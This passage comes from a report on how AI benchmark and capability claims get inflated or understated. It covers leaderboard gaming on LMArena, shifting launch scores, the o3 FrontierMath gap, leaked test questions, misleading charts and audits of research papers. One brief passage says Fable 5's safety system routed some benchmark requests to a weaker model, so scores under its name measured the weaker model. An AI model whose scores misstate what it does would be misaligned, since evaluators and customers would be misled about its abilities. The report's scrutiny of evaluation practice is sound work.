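LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the bias. Singh and colleagues' paper gives two conflicting results for their simulation: a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and about 50 from testing twenty. LMArena replied that the gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The bell-curve arithmetic gives about 14 points for that many votes, so the estimate is plausible. Eleven points would raise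 a model's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to less than 52%, but could still move the model up a few places in a crowded ranking.

The error due to luck also shrinks as new votes come in. If a score is 20 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 3,000 fair votes will cut the error to about 5. By then, the company has already announced its ranking. LMArena agreed that if a developer tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived.

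If the variants really differ, some of the gain from testing many of them comes from finding the one that visitors like best rather than from luck, and LMArena considers that a good thing. But a model can be tuned to please Arena's visitors without getting much better at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that an AI model, rather than people, judges ArenaHard, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be different.

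The software developer Simon Willison thought LMArena's public reply had skipped the most interesting point, which was that developers who can try dozens of models and hide the failures have a strong incentive to game the system, and that the hidden scores would have been useful to everyone. Most of the paper's senior authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, but this doesn't affect the argument about hidden scores.

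Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled users because it didn't seem that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released. Meta denied boosting its scores artificially. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) recount that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. Each score may have been accurate for the model tested, even though no single model had achieved them all.

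#### Scores that changed overnight

Repeated runs have also raised suspicion more recently. OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and reposted it later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini compared archived copies and found that Astra's rate of hallucination (made-up facts) had fallen from 4.2% to 2%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, Astra stayed at 97.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78%. By the next day, Astra's hallucination rate was back at 4.2% and Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score was 83%.

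The changes in the mathematics scores look less suspicious given how small the test is. The hardest tier has 43 problems, two of which are public, leaving 41. All the published scores match whole numbers out of 41. Astra solved 40, and the figure for Fable 5.1 went from 36 to 32 to 34. A score of 34 out of 41 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 91%, so both earlier figures OpenAI published for Fable 5.1 were within the margin of error of the final one.

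OpenAI said the changes were fixes to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Some of them helped rivals, such as Fable 5.1, which gained 1.5 points on a health benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, said scores often change in the last hours before a launch, but wanted companies to explain what had changed. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noted that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to raise their scores. They also complained that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test, so outsiders can't calculate its margin of error. OpenAI seems at least as likely to have been hasty as to have made the changes to mislead, particularly since it reversed the most flattering ones within a day or so.

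### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known gap between a developer's score and an outsider's also involves FrontierMath. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored 25.2% on the benchmark, compared with a previous best of 2.0% (The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI, which had developed the benchmark, tested the model and got a score of about 10%.

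OpenAI disclosed the conditions. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said on the launch livestream that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing time on each problem. The December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's later result, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, but most people remembered only the higher one.

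Three things had changed between the two tests:

- **The model.** OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, adjusted for chat and everyday products.
- **The computing time and tools.** The released version could not use as much computing time as the preview. Epoch also thought that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, the software that runs the model and gives it tools.
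- **The problems.** OpenAI may have used an early set of 180, while Epoch used a later set of 290.

The change of problems can't easily explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on the 180 early problems means about 45 correct answers. If the later set included all of those problems, and o3 failed every new one, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%.

ARC Prize's results suggest how much a score can depend on the model version and the computing time. On the group's first benchmark, the December preview scored 76% with less computing and 88% with more, while the released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that the preview cost $200 per puzzle for the lower score and $20,000 for the higher. Few customers would have paid for that performance even if OpenAI had sold it. The released model at its medium setting cost about $2.50 per puzzle,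 on a newer and harder set.

The smaller o3-mini had already shown a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's tests and 11% in Epoch's (*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*). Epoch suggested much the same reasons for the gap, so the scaffold and computing time probably matter a lot even when the model stays the same.

OpenAI's evidence supported its December statement, and Epoch's test couldn't refute it because Epoch tested a different system with fewer resources. But the shared name was misleading, because someone who chose o3 in April based on the December result got a weaker model than the one demonstrated. OpenAI could have prevented most of the confusion by giving the two models different names, or by retesting the released version and announcing the lower score just as prominently.

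Neither figure is exact, because the test had errors. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, 42% of the total (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). The gap was also a poor reason to doubt that AI could do hard mathematics, since Astra solved 40 out of 41 problems on the hardest tier.

### Leaked questions

Leaked questions can greatly inflate a score. In the invented law exam, a model whose true score is 55% would get 72% if it had memorized the answers to about 38% of the questions and got 55% of the rest right, because 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.55 ≈ 0.72. This can happen without anyone cheating, since developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web and popular tests are widely copied online.

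In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) discuss the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. When researchers wrote new questions of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them, probably because the models had seen some of the originals. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret. They add that secrecy alone won't stop models from gradually becoming better suited to a popular test than to the ability it is meant to measure, because developers keep the training methods that raise scores on it.

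FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, but OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. It commissioned 300 problems and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The public learned about the funding only when OpenAI announced o3. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was verbal. There is no evidence that it did train on them, and Epoch can use the 50 it kept back to check, so Branford and Kraft seem to go too far when they argue that such a deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But a verbal promise is a weak safeguard for a result that a company will advertise, and Epoch has acknowledged that it should have been more open.

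A benchmark score can give a false impression if the model has practised on similar questions, even when the test answers haven't leaked. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the o3 preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The model scored 76% and 88% on a separate set of puzzles that isn't public, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers. But it had practised on puzzles of the same type, and anyone using the scores to judge how well it handles unfamiliar problems would need to know that.

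### Misleading charts

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it showed a bar chart in which the bar for GPT-5's 52.8% on a coding test was taller than the bar for the older o3's 69.1%. The EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* notes that the chart was meant to show that GPT-5 was better at coding. The error was so easy to spot that carelessness seems a better explanation than deceit. A company that wanted to mislead people would do better with a technically correct chart.

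A chart of true benchmark scores can exaggerate the difference between them if its vertical axis starts above zero. On an axis that starts at zero, the bars for the MMLU scores of Claude 3 Opus (86.8%) and GPT-4 (86.4%) are almost the same height. If the axis starts at 86%, the bar for Claude 3 Opus is twice as tall as the bar for GPT-4.

Charts can also mislead by leaving out the margin of error, as people complained about Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.1 the same week. If the margin is about four points either way, as in the invented law exam, a two-point difference between models could easily be chance, but a chart without the margin makes it look like a clear win. Comparing the models task by task can reduce this uncertainty, but few announcements include enough detail for readers to do this.

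### Tests that measure something else

Even a fair score on a clean test can mislead if the test doesn't measure the ability in its name. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found weaknesses in nearly all of them.

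| What the review looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses error estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Definitions were given for 78.2% of the benchmarks, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". So only about 41% of the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) had a definition that most people would accept.

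Many benchmarks reuse questions from human exams, which can introduce weaknesses that are easy to miss. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on it and still struggle with large numbers. Bean and colleagues consider another benchmark, GSM8K, a generally valid test of school mathematics, but its creators also present it as useful for studying reasoning, and part of its difficulty is reading comprehension. A company that uses a GSM8K score to claim its model is good at "reasoning" has moved from level 1 to level 3 on the scope scale.

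The review doesn't show that most benchmarks are useless, although Branford and Kraft cite it to support the view that many are. A benchmark may be valid even if its authors never defended its validity. The reviewers also agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read, with a kappa of 0.52. They excluded tests that companies released without peer review, so the percentages may not apply to the benchmarks in launch announcements.

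### Developers' scores and independent scores

For some recent models, outsiders' results can be set beside the developers' own.

| Model and measure | Developer | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini on FrontierMath (2025) | 32% | 11% |
| o3 on FrontierMath (2024 and 2025) | 25.2% | about 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 99.99% | 99.9% with a powerful harness, 63% with the standard one |
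| Claude Opus 5 overall (2026) | close to Claude Fable 5 | ahead of Claude Fable 5 |

Astra's lead in mathematics held up in Epoch AI's broader comparison, but its overall lead was small and it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives it 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026, compared with 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Anyone who judged the models mainly by the FrontierMath scores in OpenAI's announcement would have expected a bigger overall lead.

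In the last row of the table, the developer claimed less than an independent ranking suggested. In July 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as coming close to Fable 5 at half the price, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Opus 5 was "not more capable overall". But *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (Willison, 2026) notes that the independent testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 5 first at launch. Anthropic may have been modest, or may have cared about abilities that the ranking didn't cover.

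The outsiders may also have underrated Fable 5. Its safety system passed some requests to a weaker model, and several independent organisations reported that they couldn't fully evaluate it (*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*). On one programming benchmark, the system sent every request to the weaker model, so a score reported under Fable 5's name would have measured only the weaker model's performance.

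## How often are AI announcements inflated, and by whom?

No published study seems to have measured inflation in a representative sample of AI laboratories' announcements, so the overall rate is unknown. Researchers have measured related things, such as how often developers test what they say is new about a model, and how often medical researchers claim that an AI program matches doctors. The results are mixed, and some are alarming.

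### Developers' reports and scores

In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) drew 40 technical reports at random from 64 on open-weight language models, which anyone can download. This is the nearest thing to a random sample of developers' documents. In 28 of the 40, the developers claimed that some part of the model's design or training was new, making 73 such claims in all. The proper test of such a claim is to train the model with and without the new part while keeping its size and training data the same. Only 19 of the claims (26%) came with a test like that. Another 20 came with a comparison in which other things had changed too, and 34 came with no comparison.

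Türkoğlu stresses that an untested claim can still be true. But there is some reason for doubt, because when other researchers tested many proposed improvements to this type of model under the same conditions, most didn't help. The count is also less reliable than it looks, because two AI models did the coding, a third settled their disagreements, and no human had checked the results when the paper came out. The claims are about why a model performs well, which matters more to other developers than to customers.

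Developers copied at least some of their rivals' benchmark scores from other documents in 22 of the same 40 reports. They reran the rival models under one set of conditions in only eight.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded the evidence for 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards, which are short documents that accompany AI models, and 24 reports by HELM, a testing project at Stanford University. About 38% of the claims were well supported, 20% were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26% well supported and 28% unsubstantiated. Because the sample mixes developers' claims with HELM's, it can't give a rate for developers alone.

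Benchmark scores look more reliable than these claims. Epoch AI tested one leading model from each of eight companies on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and compared its results with the published scores. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

Each comparison has a standard error of two or three points, so a small exaggeration could easily escape notice in any one of them. Seven of the eight companies reported their own scores (Mistral's came from a third party), and six of those seven scores were higher than Epoch AI's. The seven averaged 1.1 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about one point lower to three points higher if the errors are independent. Developers may have tilted their scores slightly in their own favour, but an average inflation of five points on this test is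 very unlikely.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a score, so most scores could not be checked against another party's. Where several organisations had published results on the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (52%). In a broader set of pairs with more than one reporter, the figure was 7.2%. Honest testers can get different scores by using different prompts, so neither the 52% nor the 7.2% measures how often scores are inflated.

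Poor documentation makes such disagreements hard to resolve. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had tested. The outsiders' records included an average of 17% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers' records included none.

There is also some evidence on claims that a model is "state of the art", which appear in the abstracts of more than 30% of papers at some major AI conferences. Oh compared the top models on ten leaderboards, two at a time, and called the higher-scoring model's lead fragile if it failed any of three tests:

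- The lead is more than a fifth of the typical variation in the gap from task to task.
- The leader wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Nobody could reverse the order by removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer.

Between 39% and 75% of the leads were fragile, depending on the leaderboard. The two language-model leaderboards were among the most stable, at 39% and 44%. But these leads came from rankings, and most may never have been the subject of a claim. The percentages are a rough guide to how often a "state of the art" claim would be shaky if it rested only on the ranking.

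### Audits of scientific papers

Several teams have audited papers by scientists who use AI in their own fields. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 studies that compared AI programs with expert clinicians at reading medical images. In 61 of the abstracts, the researchers stated that the AI did at least as well as the clinicians, and in 23 of those they called it superior.

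The reviewers judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the design or analysis could have skewed the result. Since 61 of the 81 claimed parity or better, at least 38 (61 + 58 − 81) must have both made that claim and had a high risk of bias. The typical study compared the AI with only four experts. Only nine studies were prospective (planned before the researchers collected the data), and six of these took place in a real clinic.

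In 31 papers, the researchers said in the discussion section that the field needed further prospective work. Only nine papers included that warning in the abstract, and none of the 23 claiming superiority did. This omission is serious because many people read only the abstract.

Still, the 61 abstracts show how often researchers made strong claims, not how often they overclaimed. Developers whose program matched four radiologists on a set of old scans can accurately say so. The clearest overclaims in the review are about readiness. In seven papers, researchers wrote that their program could now be used in clinical practice, but only two of those programs had been tested prospectively in a real clinic. On that evidence, at least five of the 81 papers, or 6%, overclaimed.

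Nagendran and colleagues also found two published randomised trials. A program for diagnosing cataracts in children had been 98% accurate in an earlier study but was 87% accurate in the trial, where senior consultants scored 99%. In the other trial, doctors who used a program that pointed out polyps during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 29% of patients, compared with 20% for doctors without it. A general suspicion of hype would not have helped readers tell which program would work well in the clinic.

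*Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 62 papers from 2019 that used machine learning to predict outcomes in cancer, mostly for patients who already had it. The reviewers searched for words such as "excellent", "perfect" and "novel", then read the surrounding text to decide whether the evidence justified them. In 35 papers (56%), they judged at least one word to be too strong or leading.

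The 56% figure is closer to a measure of overclaiming, though a single misplaced "novel" is enough for a paper to be counted. Some of the team's findings about the results are more worrying. One group planned five models but reported two, and another reported only the "most robust" of its four. In 32 of the 36 papers to which the question applied, the researchers compared their own models in the discussion, although none had made such a comparison an aim or calculated how many patients it would require.

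#### Leaked data

Data leakage occurs when information that a model shouldn't have gets into its training or its test. For example, the same patient's scan may be in both the training set and the test set, or a model meant to predict a disease may be given records of the drug that doctors prescribe for it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

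Nobody knows what share of all such papers the 648 represent. In the reviews that give a total, the share with leakage ranges from 15% (18 of 122 papers in neuroimaging) to 100% (all 17 papers on satellite images). About a quarter of the 648 come from a single review of legal research, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses from four prominent papers in which complex models had predicted civil wars better than a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models were no longer substantially better in any of the four. But leakage produces false results rather than overclaims, because scientists who don't know about a leak can describe their results accurately and still be wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan add that losing a result this way doesn't prove the original claim wrong, since better evidence might still support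 it.

#### Weak opponents

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined research that used AI to solve the equations that describe how fluids flow. Engineers already have good conventional methods for this, and the point of using AI is to get an answer faster. They found 82 papers that compared the speed of AI and conventional methods. Of these, 76 reported that AI was faster, but 60 of those 76 (79%) compared it with an unfairly weak conventional method.

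Most of the unfair comparisons were between methods that weren't equally accurate. Suppose a conventional program takes 100 seconds to produce a precise answer and one second to produce a rough one, while an AI takes two seconds to produce an equally rough answer. The AI is 50 times as fast as the conventional program when that program gives a precise answer, but half as fast when both give rough ones. Other papers compared the AI with an inefficient conventional method when much better ones were available.

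McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional methods, which outperformed the AI in seven. The AI still did better in the other three. They mostly picked highly cited papers on simpler problems, so AI wouldn't necessarily lose 70% of fair comparisons across the field. The fair comparisons in the review tended to show smaller gains from AI than the unfair ones.

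### Why these rates don't add up to an average

| Researchers | Sample | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkoğlu | 73 claims of novelty | No controlled comparison | 74% |
| Mahule | 412 claims in model documents | Unsubstantiated | 20% |
| Epoch AI | 8 benchmark scores | Significantly different when retested | 0% |
| Reuel and colleagues | 181 groups of scores | Differed by more than 5% | 52% |
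| Nagendran and colleagues | 81 papers on medical images | High risk of bias | 72% |
| Dhiman and colleagues | 62 papers on cancer | Overly strong wording | 56% |
| McGreivy and Hakim | 76 papers on fluids | Weak opponent | 79% |

The last column's 50% average can't be read as the share of AI claims that are inflated, because the rows count different units and use different definitions. The units include single claims, groups of scores and whole papers, and a long paper has more chances to contain an overstatement than a single claim has. Only the cancer review judged wording, while most of the others measured weaknesses in the evidence, which a paper can have without overstating its results.

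The samples have their own biases. Researchers tend to audit a field when they already suspect a problem, which pushes up the rates they find. Other samples leave out the cases most likely to be bad. Türkoğlu, for instance, could include only models with a linked paper, which excluded 80 of the 171 model designs in the library. *RIGOURATE* has a much larger sample, 872 papers from two AI conferences, but it includes only papers that received the same score from every reviewer.

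Applying these rates to the frontier laboratories, which build the most capable models, would be just as risky. Most of the studies that Nagendran's team reviewed had academic funding, and only nine of the 81 had purely commercial funding. A frontier laboratory might exaggerate more, because it has far more money at stake and doesn't have to get its announcement past a journal's reviewers. But thousands of customers can try a new model on the day it comes out, which could make a laboratory more careful, while hardly anyone will ever rerun an obscure program for predicting cancer survival. We can't tell from the audits which effect is larger.

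### Who does the inflating?

Researchers make the first claims about their systems, and *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) argues that they are a major source of hype. Investors and funders want novelty quickly, which gives researchers a reason to play up their inventions and play down problems with safety and reliability. Many also test their systems in more controlled conditions than users will face, and describe the results in terms that go beyond what they tested, such as "language understanding" for a high score on multiple-choice questions.

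Thais objects to researchers at Google DeepMind calling a Go-playing program "superhuman" and saying it worked "without human knowledge", because humans designed it. This example is weak, since the program did play better than any human and learned without studying human games. Thais's general argument is still plausible and fits the Cardiff team's view that scientists bear most of the responsibility for exaggeration in health news. Nobody has measured researchers' share of the responsibility in AI.

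*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card, which is Anthropic's own technical document. Some of those results depend on internal software, private test methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Simula's analysts found similar practices across the industry, and thought Anthropic gave more information about model comparisons and possible contamination than OpenAI and Google did in the cards they reviewed.

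When outsiders can't reproduce a result, readers have to trust the company, but this isn't evidence of inflation, since the result may still be accurate. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers shouldn't trust the company, and that model releases and their documents are best read as advertising aimed at customers and investors. That is a sensible way to read the headline and the choice of tests, but it is too cynical about the numbers, because Epoch AI's results closely matched the developers' own.

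Executives can post claims without waiting for a technical document. Thais recalls that Tesla's Elon Musk called self-driving "almost" a solved problem in 2015, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2017 that the industry could achieve it "right now". Both were badly wrong about the timing. But memorable quotations are a biased sample, because nobody collects the posts in which an executive was careful. When GPT-4 came out, for example, Sam Altman claimed less in his post about the bar exam than OpenAI did in its announcement.

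University press offices are known to exaggerate health research. In the first Cardiff study, about a third of the relevant releases overstated causal claims. No similar count exists for their releases about AI, but the Illinois Tech release on the bar exam, which mixed up two of GPT-4's results, shows that they can exaggerate there too. A university whose staff helped test a famous model has some of the same reasons to boast as the company that built it.

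#### Journalists

Journalists seem to take much of their AI news from the industry. In Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024), Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, describes a 2018 study of British news, which found that nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Canadian researchers found that their country's newspapers covered AI more as business than as science and quoted very few critics. A review of 30 studies from various countries found that coverage was largely positive and focused on economics.

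These studies suggest that journalists don't correct many of the claims they receive, but they don't show how often journalists exaggerate. If a reporter accurately repeats a company's inflated claim, the Cardiff method would attribute the exaggeration to the company. A positive story may also be correct. The studies mostly examine coverage from before ChatGPT. Nielsen cites early work on British headlines about newer systems, which found that they alternated between great promise and imminent danger. Many people in the industry complain that coverage is relentlessly negative, but the research gives them little support.

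### Companies that talk about AI

Banks, retailers and manufacturers now make AI announcements too. When they exaggerate how much they use or invest in AI, people call this AI washing. Outsiders can partly check such claims by looking at hiring, because a company building its own AI needs people with AI skills.

Li's *AI Washing* compares what 721 American public companies outside the technology sector said about their plans to develop AI in-house with how many AI specialists they employed between 2016 and 2024. Li used language models to find the statements in calls with investors, and employees' online résumés to identify the specialists. Companies that talked more about AI did employ more AI specialists, but mostly because some companies, such as large ones with big research budgets, do more of both. When a given company started to talk about AI more than it used to, its later hiring didn't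 rise to match.

Li also counted 246 incidents, up to mid-2022, in which a company talked about its AI plans and then hired nobody for AI work over the next two years. One company can account for several incidents, so dividing 246 by 721 doesn't show that a third of companies engaged in AI washing. An unfulfilled plan also isn't necessarily an overclaim, since managers may have meant what they said and then lost their budget. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) similarly distinguishes a detailed plan to use AI from a report that a company is using it.

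Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, avoided that problem by looking only at how companies described investments they had already made. Ju ranked each company against its peers from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest) on how much it talked about these investments and on the share of its staff with AI skills, then subtracted the staff rank from the talk rank. A company ranked 9 for talk and 3 for staff scores +6, which counts as AI washing. A company with the opposite ranks scores −6, which Ju calls "AI hushing". Companies may keep quiet about real investments so that rivals don't learn what they are doing.

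This is a good way to rank companies by how much they exaggerate, but it can't measure how much exaggeration there is overall. If every company doubled its talk about AI and hired nobody, the ranks would stay the same. The method also assumes that skilled staff are a fair measure of investment, but a company that buys its AI from a supplier may need very few of them.

### The Erdős posts of October 2025

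In the Erdős episode, a claim became inflated inside the company. It began with the word "open" on Thomas Bloom's website, which meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. That was a sensible label for one person's list of more than a thousand problems, many of them obscure.

Mark Sellke of OpenAI accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open". A reader who knew how the site worked could take this to mean that GPT-5 had found old papers, but most people would assume the problems were unsolved.

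Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science programme, then resolved the ambiguity incorrectly by writing "previously unsolved", and added that GPT-5 had made progress on other problems that had been open for decades. Only a few words had changed, but Weil's post scores 3 (new) on the novelty scale, while the evidence supported level 1 (found).

Other OpenAI staff repeated the claim before Bloom saw it. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that after Bloom objected, Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, replied, "This is embarrassing." Weil's post disappeared, and some of the staff who had spread it apologised.

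The correction took days, whereas the first careful re-evaluation of GPT-4's bar exam percentile took two months and the journal version took a year. The difference is probably that one person, Thomas Bloom, knew exactly what the evidence meant, had a public account and happened to be paying attention. Most capability claims don't have someone in that position to correct them. Journalists also did well, at least in Nusca's case, because the story already included the correction when it reached readers.

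Bloom also thought the real achievement was good enough to announce as it was, and called GPT-5's ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive". A mathematician can waste months on a problem that somebody solved in an obscure journal decades ago. If OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 had found ten forgotten solutions, it would have been right, but the post would have attracted much less attention. AI systems later solved open Erdős problems themselves, and the false post made those true claims harder to believe.

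### Promotion, haste or honest error?

The remedy for an inflated claim depends on its cause. A second reviewer would help a company that overclaims because it is in a hurry, but would do little to stop one that means to mislead.

Some inflation is clearly deliberate. Thais mentions that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, and used the results in its marketing. Li's data also show signs of calculation. Shortly before selling new shares, companies talked much more about AI in calls with investors without hiring more people to work on it. Investors rewarded AI talk roughly seven times as strongly then as at other times. After ChatGPT's release, AI talk also rose among companies whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price, again without a matching rise in hiring. These patterns are hard to explain as random mistakes.

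Competition also increases exaggeration. Ju found more AI washing among companies whose rivals had invested heavily in research. To test whether the rivals' spending was the cause, Ju used tax credits that made research cheaper for companies in other states but not for the company in question, and exaggeration still rose. The effect was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in competitive pressure raised Ju's measure of AI washing by about 15% of a standard deviation. Both Ju's and Li's results are about public companies in general, and a frontier laboratory may behave quite differently.

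The best-known blunders by laboratories look more like haste than deception. Weil made his claim in front of mathematicians who followed the topic, and Bloom could refute it in two sentences. Someone trying to deceive people would not pick a lie so easy to check. The chart at the launch of GPT-5, on which the lower score had the taller bar, was a similar case. Such mistakes are not random, however, because someone whose job is to promote a company's work in science, as Weil's was at OpenAI, will naturally check a disappointing result more carefully than an exciting one.

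Honest error is probably most common in ordinary research. Narayanan has had several reproducibility failures in his own machine learning work, expects more, and doesn't regard them as a sign of carelessness. Some of the weak baselines that McGreivy and Hakim found are probably honest errors too, since choosing the fastest conventional method for an equation takes expertise that a machine learning researcher may not have.

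Researchers could learn more by checking what each explanation predicts.

| If the main cause is | Researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Deliberate promotion | More inflation before share sales, caveats that staff deleted from drafts, false claims that return after a correction |
| Competition | More inflation just after a rival's launch, and less where a company has no close rivals |
| Haste | Fewer errors when staff have more time to check, and quick corrections |
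| Honest error | Errors in both directions, with no link to money or timing |

The direction of errors is the easiest to study, because it requires only public documents. If mistakes were equally likely to favor a company or hurt it, the chance that at least nine out of ten would favor it would be 11/1,024, or about 1%. A record that one-sided would make pure accident unlikely, but it wouldn't prove dishonesty, because staff who look hard only for errors that hurt the company will leave the favorable ones in place.

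Drafts and internal messages would be better evidence of intent, since they can show whether someone knew about a problem before publication. Outsiders rarely see them except in lawsuits, and the announcements involved in lawsuits are not a random sample.

An experiment could test whether overclaims come mainly from haste and honest error. AI companies could agree to something like the British trial of health press releases. A day before launch, independent checkers would compare a random half of the companies' announcements with the technical documents and suggest corrections. If haste and honest error are the main causes, companies should accept most of the corrections, and the checked announcements should contain fewer overclaims than the rest. If companies often kept a claim after a checker had shown them that the evidence didn't support it, haste would no longer be a good explanation.

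## How often are AI capabilities understated or wrongly dismissed?

Nobody knows how often people wrongly dismiss an AI capability, because nobody has checked a sample of dismissals. *Frontier Lag* comes closest to a measurement. In it, Gringras and Salahshoor worked out how far the models in academic studies trail the best ones available. There is also evidence from mathematics, where experts publicly explained why they doubted AI, and about a year later AI systems were proving famous conjectures.

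### Tests of old models

Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database of academic work for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303. They kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on a practical task, such as diagnosing patients or writing code, and reported a numerical result. They used a language model for most of the reading and compared its answers with a sample they had coded by hand.

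They then subtracted the ECI score of the highest-scoring model in each paper from that of the best model the public could use when the tests took place. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers where they could calculate one. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

The median gap of 10.45 points depends heavily on a guess about when researchers tested their models. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication, because more than 80% of the papers they could read in full don't give a test date. The median would be 14.84 points if the tests took place on the day of publication, and 3.83 if they took place a year earlier. It was 3.52 in the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, but those papers may not be typical, since 28% of medical papers gave a date and only 5% of coding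 papers did. Researchers who record the date may also choose models more carefully. The gap stayed above zero and kept growing under every assumption Gringras and Salahshoor tried, so the evidence that it exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

Some papers are much further behind. In 995 of the 12,643 papers from 2025 and 2026 (8%), the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, with a typical gap of 29 points. Many named only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5, so a few may have used a better model. If the version is guessed from the date instead, the overall median gap falls only to 9.01 points.

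Researchers also often leave out the settings they used. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21% stated in the full text whether it was on, and 2% did so in the abstract. Small losses from poor settings can compound. If nine settings each reduce a model's performance by a tenth, and the effects are independent, the model keeps only 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% of its performance.

### Does the lag make AI look worse?

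An old test misleads readers when they apply its results to new models, and researchers often encourage this by generalizing about AI. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts (interval 47.3 to 57.9%) drew a conclusion about AI or language models as a class. The odds of an abstract doing so rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

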